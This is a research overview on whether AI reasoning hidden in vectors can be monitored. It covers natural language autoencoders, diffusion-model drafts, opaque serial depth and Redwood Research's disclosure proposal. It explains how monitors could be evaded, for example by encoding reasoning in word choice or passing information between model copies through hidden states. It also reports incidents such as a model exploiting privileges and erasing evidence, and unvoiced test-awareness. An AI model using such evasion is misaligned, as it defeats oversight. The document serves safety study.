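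The experiments provide a little evidence about how reinforcement learning affects readability, because DiffusionGemma has already had some. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged the drafts of diffusion models readable partly because the usual training gives the drafts no purpose except predicting text. The technical report describes a second training stage that rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer steps. The number of tokens it finished per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and its answers became almost half as long. DeepMind found the drafts largely readable after this training, so moderate reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have made them opaque.

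This training may also have been unusually good for readability. It made the model more certain about each word, which leaves less in the vectors besides the most likely token, and it reduced the number of steps in which hidden reasoning could build up. A developer who wanted the best answers instead of the fastest ones might reward a model for using many steps and keeping several options open. For now, raising this model's step limit would help little, since its accuracy improves only slightly beyond 48 steps.

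The experiments also provide little evidence about larger models. DiffusionGemma uses 3.8 billion parameters for each token, probably far fewer than a frontier model uses. According to *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, simple classifiers trained to detect 56 concepts in Gemma's hidden states largely worked on DiffusionGemma too, but Engels and colleagues struggled to get the logit lens to work on its middle layers. The vectors may therefore be easy to translate more because of how the model builds them than because its internal states are generally readable.

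Redwood's classification has its own weakness. It counts as low-depth any diffusion model that passes only words. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that these models, too, will reason less legibly than ordinary ones, especially after heavy reinforcement learning, because they change so many words at once. They considered adding a limit on how much text a model may produce in one pass. They thought a sentence at a time would be fine and 10,000 tokens would be concerning, and DiffusionGemma's 256 falls in between. Such a limit would address the problem with the square numbers more directly than a rule about vectors, since a model that passed only words could change its answer from 9 to 8 in the same way.

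Several experiments could narrow the disagreement. Google could repeat the word-replacement test on the model before and after reinforcement learning, and then on larger models with larger canvases. Researchers could also design monitorability tests that fit within one canvas, where ordinary text provides no intermediate checkpoints.

A developer could also make the restriction permanent, so that the vectors carry only a few likely words at each position. The experiments suggest that this would reduce accuracy only slightly. The resulting mixtures would still count as unreadable under Redwood's rule, but the model could no longer use anything outside the list. It might still use those words to mean something other than what people mean by them.

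## Natural language autoencoders: translating activations into text

DiffusionGemma's vectors are fairly easy to translate because the model builds them from word probabilities. Most hidden states have no such link to words, and the logit lens gives only a list of single tokens for them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a short description of a hidden state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented the method, which Anthropic had already used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The researchers train the NLA by trying to rebuild the original vector from the description alone.

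### From vector to text and back

An NLA is trained for one target model, which itself doesn't change. Researchers first run the target on a large amount of text and collect its hidden states, also called activations, at one layer. They then train two more models, which both start as copies of the target:

1. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation h goes into the prompt in place of one token's embedding, and the verbaliser writes four or five snippets about it, using up to about 500 tokens.
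2. The reconstructor sees only this text. It has the target's layers up to the one under study, plus a final step that turns its last hidden state into ĥ, an estimate of h.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here z is the text that the verbaliser writes about h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate ĥ. The reconstructor learns through ordinary backpropagation. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller reconstruction error.

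Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − average h‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The loss doesn't require z to be readable, and in some early runs the verbaliser's text became garbled while the FVE went up. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They first trained both copies on these descriptions, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to this starting style. The text therefore reads like a report of a model's thoughts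 partly because the verbaliser was first trained to imitate Claude's guesses about them.

The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### What the translations revealed

In one demonstration, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

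In the safety audit, researchers also used an NLA to study why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

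The most relevant test for monitoring looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested without writing this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of transcripts flagged. But in a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the NLA revealed less suspicion than the model wrote, apparently because the 50 tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside that passage showed no suspicion.

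NLA descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus NLA's description wrongly stated that the passage cited a particular chronicle. The rate of false claims about the input text was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check anything important by another method.

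*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good control for the possibility that the verbaliser only works out what text the target was reading and retells it. The control uses three versions of the same model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word. All three read identical text, but the NLA's descriptions varied with the hidden word, so the verbaliser must have got that information from the activations.

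The same experiment used an NLA trained only on the original model, so it also suggests that NLAs can work on fine-tuned copies. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model.

### Why a good reconstruction can still mislead

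Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the vector. If s is the swap, the new text is s(z) and the new reconstructor is R′, so

R′(s(z)) = R(z)

The rebuilt vector and the loss are the same, but a person reading the text would get every statement about rewards backwards. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a monitor will understand the text correctly, because the score stays the same under any consistent relabelling.

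A complete swap is unlikely in practice, since both copies start out using words in their ordinary senses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. That is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but it doesn't rule out swapped meanings, which a paraphrase would preserve. Denamganaï cites an experiment with an NLA that was started from implausible descriptions. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version, although a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. The plausibility of the text evidently depends heavily on the starting descriptions and barely affects the score.

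Text can also be true but too vague to help a monitor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction requires only enough information to identify an activation. A street address similarly identifies a house without describing what happens inside.

Denamganaï tested this difference on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, using about 95 real conversations for each. A monitor read the NLA's text and had to rank several short accounts of the conversation. In the easy version, the wrong accounts described other conversations. In the hard version, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the monitor achieved over reading unrelated evidence:

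gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) ÷ (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

On the easy version, monitors gained 58 to 74% for Qwen. On the hard version, an AI judge reading the NLA's text gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge gained 92 to 100% when it read the conversation instead. The NLA did better than the logit lens, which gained at most 7%. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gained 19%.

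This is a demanding test of a description of one activation, and it mostly supports the advice to read for themes. But the details can matter a lot for oversight. For example, "The model is deciding what to do with the logs" would be a correct theme whether the model was about to archive them or delete them.

More training doesn't necessarily make an NLA's text more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and tracked how useful the text was for several auditing tasks. All the scores improved a lot in the first 100 rounds. After that, the text became less informative about when a book was written and how the model solved maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbaliser replaced this information with content more useful for rebuilding the vector.

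The loss makes an NLA likely to leave out information that explains little of the variance in the activations, even when that information matters for monitoring. Suppose that a decision to deceive the user accounts for 0.1% of the variance. Leaving it out would lower the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by at most 0.001, so the verbaliser would score better by describing the topic of the conversation or the style of the text instead.

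### Coconut disguised as written reasoning

In an NLA, the target model never uses the translation. It does in the disguised system that Sheffield and colleagues wanted their rule to exclude, where every final hidden state passes through a long block of NLA text on its way to the next pass:

h₁ → text → ĥ₁ → forward pass → h₂ → text → ĥ₂ → forward pass → …

The developer would then use reinforcement learning to reward the whole system for correct answers.

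On the problem about John's lawn, this system would produce six blocks of English where Coconut has six vectors, so an inspector would see text between every pair of passes. But if each ĥ matched its h, the developer could remove the text to save time, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, without changing the answers.

The text would need to be long. A hidden state in Gemma 3 1B has room for 18,432 bits and a token carries at most 18, so storing every bit would take at least

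18,432 ÷ 18 = 1,024 tokens

Even that assumes the system uses every token in the vocabulary equally often, which would produce gibberish. If grammar and meaning limited each token to the equivalent of 16 equally likely choices, or 4 bits, the block would take 4,608 tokens. A real system could use fewer, because the next pass doesn't need every bit of the vector.

The system could produce fluent text and still be unsafe to monitor. Three of the blocks could describe the lawn correctly while encoding the number of cuts in their choice of adjectives. The reward depends on transmitting the vector and giving the answer 300, so training doesn't favor a plain statement that John pays for three cuts.

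Under Redwood's rule, the text doesn't count as readable, so the system's depth grows with every step, as Coconut's does, and the NLA's own computation adds more. If the text did count, the system would appear hardly deeper than an ordinary model that reasons in writing.

The system is hypothetical, and current NLAs lose too much information to copy Coconut exactly. The argument doesn't depend on an exact copy, because a channel that preserved 70% of the variance could carry much reasoning that its words don't express.

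### When the model doesn't need the text

An ordinary chain of thought, the text in this disguised loop and an NLA used for monitoring can all look like a record of the model's thinking. They differ in whether the model uses the text and in what gave the words their meaning:

| Text | Does the answer depend on it? | What shapes the words |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought on a task the model can't do silently | Yes | Human writing, then rewards for good answers |
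| Text in the disguised loop | Yes | Encoding the vector, and rewards for good answers |
| NLA text used for monitoring | No | Imitated descriptions, then encoding the vector |

When Qwen3-8B wrote 4,858 instead of 4,898 in a long multiplication, the mistake carried through to its answer. By contrast, if an NLA wrongly reported that John's grass takes six months to grow back instead of four, the target model would still use four and answer 300. Researchers have to look for translation errors separately because the model's performance would not reveal them.

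Because the translation is kept separate, the target also has no direct incentive to mislead the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA's account might be honest even when the target would lie if questioned, because training rewards the verbaliser for encoding the activation as fully as possible. That protection would weaken if a developer penalised the target whenever the NLA's text looked suspicious. The target could then increase its reward by changing its activations so that the NLA missed the problem, much as models trained against a chain-of-thought monitor have learned to leave their plans out of the text.

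Using an NLA this way also doesn't raise concerns about the target's own depth. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that adding one would at most triple the system's total depth, and they suggest leaving such tools out of depth reports because they aren't general-purpose reasoners.

### Testing a translation against behaviour

A translation is more convincing if it helps someone predict what the model will do. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA's text and had to decide whether the square was the cause. The researchers could check the judge's decision because they had also run the question without the square. The NLA's score stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and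 none of the researchers' changes to the method raised it.

They suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other ways of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

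Denamganaï's results on a similar test suggest instead that the translation leaves out information the activation contains, at least for the task and models tested. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, could detect whether a hint had caused the answer. The NLA's text never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading it recovered little of that information. However, the probe had to be trained to look for that one fact, whereas people use an NLA when they don't yet know what to look for.

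Researchers can also edit the text and put it back. In the couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the NLA's text to a mouse and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation:

new h = h + strength × (ĥ for edited text − ĥ for original text)

up to a rescaling of the difference. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" when the change was strong enough, and switched cleanly to the new rhyme about half the time.

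That edit put the word "mouse" into the text, so it might just have made the model more likely to say that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and made the corresponding change to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

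Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the text captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. They accept that the activation influences the choice but think it could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Monitoring may not require an answer, as long as the text can be used to predict the choice. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public service.

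A stricter test is to replace the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, because none of the original vector remains to supply what the text leaves out. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently did in Haiku 3.5, where researchers already knew which layer held the plan and had trained the NLA there. The failure in Opus might therefore be due to the choice of layer or to information missing from the text.

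Another option is to change what training rewards. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds in which a judge rewarded true claims about the passage and penalised false ones, which made those claims substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the text became vague and noncommittal. The judge could check claims only against the passage, so the reward did not directly help with claims about the model's reasoning. Training could instead reward text that lets a reader reject close but false accounts, as in Denamganaï's test, but someone would still have to know which account was true.

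### How Anthropic uses these tools now

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

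The tool suits investigations like these because people can check its suggestions against other evidence. Monitoring has to work without that check, on far more text. At about 500 tokens per activation, translating every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of translations by averaging activations over a stretch of text and translating the average. This made it easier to detect when Qwen3-8B had made up a result, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at one position.

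Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has become more worried that it will miss problems if it reads only a model's outputs and written reasoning. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the team's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. Developers may therefore come to rely on tools like NLAs mainly because written reasoning has become less informative, rather than because translation has become good enough to replace it.

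### Models that reason in vectors

None of these studies tested an NLA on a looped model or one that reasons in continuous thoughts. In the nearest test, by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B had to answer maths problems immediately, and the NLA translated the last activation before the answer. A judge then decided whether the translation mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formulas. This is a weak test of whether an NLA can read hidden reasoning, because a verbaliser could often guess a suitable technique from the problem, and naming one doesn't reveal the steps.

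An NLA would be harder to train on Coconut, and its descriptions would be harder to check. The NLA's starting descriptions come from the text before each activation, but the only text before Coconut's thoughts about the lawn is the question. A description of the question wouldn't mention that the grass takes four months to grow back, so the verbaliser would have to learn this during the main training. If it then described a thought as being about the four months, researchers couldn't check that against anything the model had written. They could use written solutions both to produce the starting descriptions and to check the verbaliser's output, as long as the model reasoned in roughly the same steps.

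But Coconut offers a natural place to put a translation back. Researchers could replace a thought with one rebuilt from the NLA's text and check that the model still answers 300. They could then change "four months" to "two months" in the text. John would then cut the grass six times a year instead of three, so the answer should change to 600. Small errors could build up over several thoughts. Comparing their effect with that of random errors of the same size would show whether the part of the vector missing from the rebuilt thought mattered.

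A looped model may need only one NLA to translate its state after every loop, because a lens fitted to one of Huginn's loops works almost as well on another. Researchers could start with problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where they know which intermediate result to look for and can test whether changing it in the NLA's text changes the model's answer.

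## Redwood Research's proposal that developers report on architecture

Researchers can count the layers of an open model and try to translate its vectors, but the most capable models are closed. Outsiders can find out how much those models compute between words only if the developers tell them. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asked AI companies to disclose enough for outside scientists to judge this. The proposal came out on September 10, nine days after the first report of looping in GPT-6 Astra.

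### Three requests to AI companies

Redwood wants each company to do three things:

1. Report regularly how far its architectures could let models reason without writing, or exchange information in hidden states. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the measure, with an outside evaluator confirming the figures.
2. Share its evidence about how monitorable its models are and how this varies with architecture and training, and let outside experts review it.
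3. Publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more hidden reasoning.

The reports would cover all near-frontier models, meaning any of a company's general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes that are never released. Redwood wants public understanding of monitorability to keep up with new designs, and points out that a company can drop a bad design more easily early in its research. Each report would ideally give the greatest depth of any near-frontier model in real use, and the depth of the models that staff use most.

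Under the second request, outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. They would publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method produces a much deeper model.

The policy would explain which designs the company considers risky, what evidence would make such a design acceptable, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants each company to report roughly how much research computing and how many researchers it devotes to these designs. This could provide the earliest warning, since companies commit these resources before they have a model to test.

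Companies could also report no-CoT capability, alongside depth or instead of it. Redwood proposes calculating the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, both with and without written reasoning. Suppose a 10-point overall gain in past models usually came with a 6-point gain without written reasoning. A new architecture that added 10 points overall and 15 without written reasoning would be improving hidden reasoning disproportionately.

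### Why depth suits a public report

A developer can calculate depth before training begins, while tests of monitorability need a trained model, and researchers don't agree on which tasks to use or how hard to push the model to evade its monitor. The calculation also takes little effort. Sheffield and colleagues think existing consumer AI models can work out a reasonably tight bound from the definition and the details of the architecture.

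Companies can also report depth without revealing much about the design. Suppose a secret model has 120 layers, hidden states of 16,384 numbers and room for about a million tokens. Redwood's approximate formula gives

120 × (4 × 14 + 20 + 17) = 11,160

The same formula gives 1,976 for Gemma 3 1B, so the company would report a depth of about 5.6 times Gemma's. A 60-layer model that ran its layers twice would get the same figure, so a rival couldn't use it to tell the two designs apart. But if the 120-layer model reasoned in 1,000 continuous thoughts, the difference would be obvious, because the figure would be about 5,600 times Gemma's.

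OpenAI's chief scientist used a similar comparison when he said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4's depth is also secret, so outsiders couldn't convert this into a number. Redwood asks companies to compare their models with an open model instead, and to publish the method.

Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth in actual use the most important figure, but they would also like to know the greatest depth at which a model still performs well. The first figure alone would not address the worry that a company can raise the number of loops in a looped model after training. The gap between the two would show how much deeper the company could run such a model without training a new one.

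### What a depth figure would miss

Redwood acknowledges that models could exchange a lot of hidden information with only a small increase in depth. Suppose 1,000 copies of the 120-layer model work together and can read each other's stored attention keys and values. If each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, in any of the copies, a hidden chain still passes through just 120 layers before it reaches a word. The copies have 1,000 times as much text between them, which adds 10 steps per layer:

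120 × (4 × 14 + 30 + 17) = 12,360

Depth would rise by only 11%, but a monitor that read the copies' messages would miss everything they passed through the stored values. Redwood therefore also asks companies to say whether their models communicate through hidden states, keep shared memories as hidden states, or receive parts of each other's stored keys and values.

Depth also stays the same when an ordinary model's text becomes garbled, shorter or less informative. A company that reported only depth would leave out these important changes, which Redwood's second request is meant to cover.

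A shallow model trained on a deep model's text might pick up some of the deep model's dangers, and its own depth figure would not reveal this. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose whether they train shallow models on text from deep ones.

### Earlier requests and the EU's code

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test and report monitorability and to consider how their decisions affect it. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argued that most policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs, but he saw no significant drawbacks to developing measures of monitorability or to using them when deciding what to train and deploy.

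In 2025, policy researchers also looked at what to do if monitorable models turned out to be less efficient, so that no company wanted to be the only one using them. They considered joint voluntary commitments, national rules and international agreements. Governments could also refuse to buy models below a given level of monitorability. These options go further than Redwood's proposal because they would commit companies to keeping their models monitorable, not only to reporting on them.

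The Frontier Model Forum recommended in January 2026 that developers publish monitorability scores "as appropriate" and, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning. The Forum said other considerations may override this advice, so a company could follow it and still adopt a much deeper design. The Forum also declined to recommend publishing the chains of thought themselves, because developers might then feel pressure to clean them up. Redwood's approach avoids that problem because companies can report depth figures and test results without showing the public any reasoning.

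The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an existing duty to disclose. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission says signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed during drafting that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. These companies must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The table compares this requirement with Redwood's proposal.

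| | Redwood's proposal | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Opaque serial depth or equivalent information | A high-level description, and how the model differs from the company's others on the market |
| Models | All near-frontier models, including internal prototypes | Models that the company places on the market |
| Timing | About every six months | By the time of release, then at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
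| Who receives it | The public, while outside experts see unredacted results | The AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them |

The company also has to tell the AI Office about material changes in the risks. The code's examples include a summary of any novel architecture that materially improves efficiency or capabilities, and information about whether people find a model's chain of thought less legible. Looping could well fall under the first example. The second applies less clearly to Astra, because its chains of thought became harder to monitor mainly because they got shorter, and a short text can still be legible. But these are only examples, and the general duty is broad enough to cover shorter chains of thought.

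The code doesn't require a depth figure, so two companies could describe the same design in ways that are hard to compare. A company can also send its report through a secure channel without publishing it, so the AI Office may know more about Astra than the researchers who argued about it in public. The code covers prototypes only partly, by requiring a company to outline the techniques it plans to use on the model over the next six months.

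### What would restraint cost?

Redwood's reports would take little effort to produce, but companies might have to give up useful designs if the reports led to pressure or rules against deeper models. Nobody knows how useful those designs would be. The policy researchers asked an informal group of technical safety researchers how much more efficient reasoning in vectors would be than reasoning in words by the time AI reached roughly human-level generality. The median guess was about ten times, but the answers varied enormously. One of the policy researchers thought companies would probably abandon written reasoning if reasoning in vectors were more than about three times as efficient.

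Published gains so far are much smaller. The hidden loop in the full-bandwidth transformer improved its scores only modestly. A frontier model might benefit more, but this result is not evidence that companies would lose much by waiting.

Waiting could also backfire if companies held back for a few years and the agreement then collapsed. They might put a great deal of computing power into the newly permitted designs at once, and capabilities could jump suddenly. Reports carry a milder version of this risk, because a company that disclosed a fiftyfold increase in depth alongside an impressive new model would show its rivals that the technique works. But rivals already hear about such techniques through leaks, as they did with Astra, and a leak gives the public much less to check than a report would.

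### Keeping secrets while proving the figures

Redwood accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property and considers this worthwhile, but it has tried to limit how much. The outside evaluator wouldn't need to see the architecture, because interviews with employees could be enough if those employees could also report false statements to the evaluator.

The check therefore depends heavily on employees being willing to contradict their employer. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter found gaps in whistleblower protection and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated, anonymous channel for whistleblowers. Without good protection, interviews would probably catch honest mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception.

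Giving outsiders this kind of access has some precedent. OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of its study of accidentally graded chains of thought. Redwood reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI discussed the problems in detail and changed the study to address the most important criticisms. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) of Apollo Research describe a closer arrangement, in which independent evaluators work inside a company and test its safety claims. Apollo has announced a first pilot towards this with OpenAI. Such evaluators could check a depth figure against the code.

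### Limit the architecture or test the result?

A fixed limit on depth could block harmless designs such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where most of the depth comes from normalisation procedures that can't do dangerous reasoning. The limit could also become outdated if researchers learned to translate hidden states reliably.

The forum debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* opens with an alternative that doesn't mention architecture. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it failed to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after they had tried hard to elicit that ability. The monitor could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. A company whose model evaded the monitor could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor.

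A critic in the same debate replies that this test would come too late. By then, the company has paid for the training run and badly wants to use the model, and starting again with a different architecture would be extremely expensive, so any dispute about the test is likely to end in favour of deployment. The test would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers already know to look for, whereas a chain of thought can reveal problems nobody expected.

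Even a good test might not detect the effect of a new architecture at first. Suppose two designs start with a no-CoT time horizon of 30 minutes, and the first design's horizon doubles with each generation while the second's triples. In the next generation, the horizons are 60 and 90 minutes, and a company might easily attribute the difference to better data. Two generations later, they are 240 and 810 minutes, and the company may have built its whole research programme around the second design.

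The proposal's defender answers that a company is easier to persuade to withdraw a design when the evidence against it is clear. That seems right, but it assumes that the evidence arrives in time. Redwood's approach avoids some of this disagreement because it sets no limit. A large increase in depth would give outsiders a reason to examine the model more closely, and DeepSeek's normalisation procedures would presumably pass such an examination quickly. But a company could report a thousandfold increase, face criticism and carry on.

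### If written reasoning is becoming less useful anyway

Some critics doubt that written reasoning is worth protecting. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, reading chains of thought is probably as easy today as it will ever be, and within a year it will very likely stop doing the job OpenAI relies on it for. One participant in the forum debate asks how anyone can still rely on monitoring after the failures of 2026, when AI agents hacked outside companies. OpenAI itself expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor, and Taylor and colleagues found that many properties behind monitorability are already weakening.

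This is a serious objection to an architectural limit, since a company could give up a better design and still lose the benefit of written reasoning. It is a weaker objection to reporting because, if chains of thought are becoming less informative, companies and governments need to know how quickly, and Redwood's second request would help them find out. *Astra is hard to monitor* also says OpenAI has no promising backup plan yet, though the company is investing more in other methods. A slower decline would leave more time to develop those methods.

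People also have a legal reason to want AI systems they can examine. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. After an incident, investigators may need to establish what an agent was trying to do, as they did from the chains of thought of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. Even a record that is only sometimes informative can help them do this.

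### What developers have done so far

No frontier developer appears to have published an independently verified depth figure for a closed model by early December 2026. Google DeepMind has published depths for its open Gemma models and released a calculator, but both came before Redwood's proposal.

Developers have done more about the second request. Korbak noted that by late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing monitorability in their system cards. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released most of the datasets from the company's monitorability tests. OpenAI's November study goes further by comparing the effects of architecture with those of training. The UK AI Security Institute also checks monitorability when it tests frontier models before their release, but this doesn't give it the coverage of internal prototypes that Redwood wants.

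OpenAI's conditional commitment to limit further declines in monitorability comes closest to the policy in Redwood's third request, but it doesn't specify the limit.
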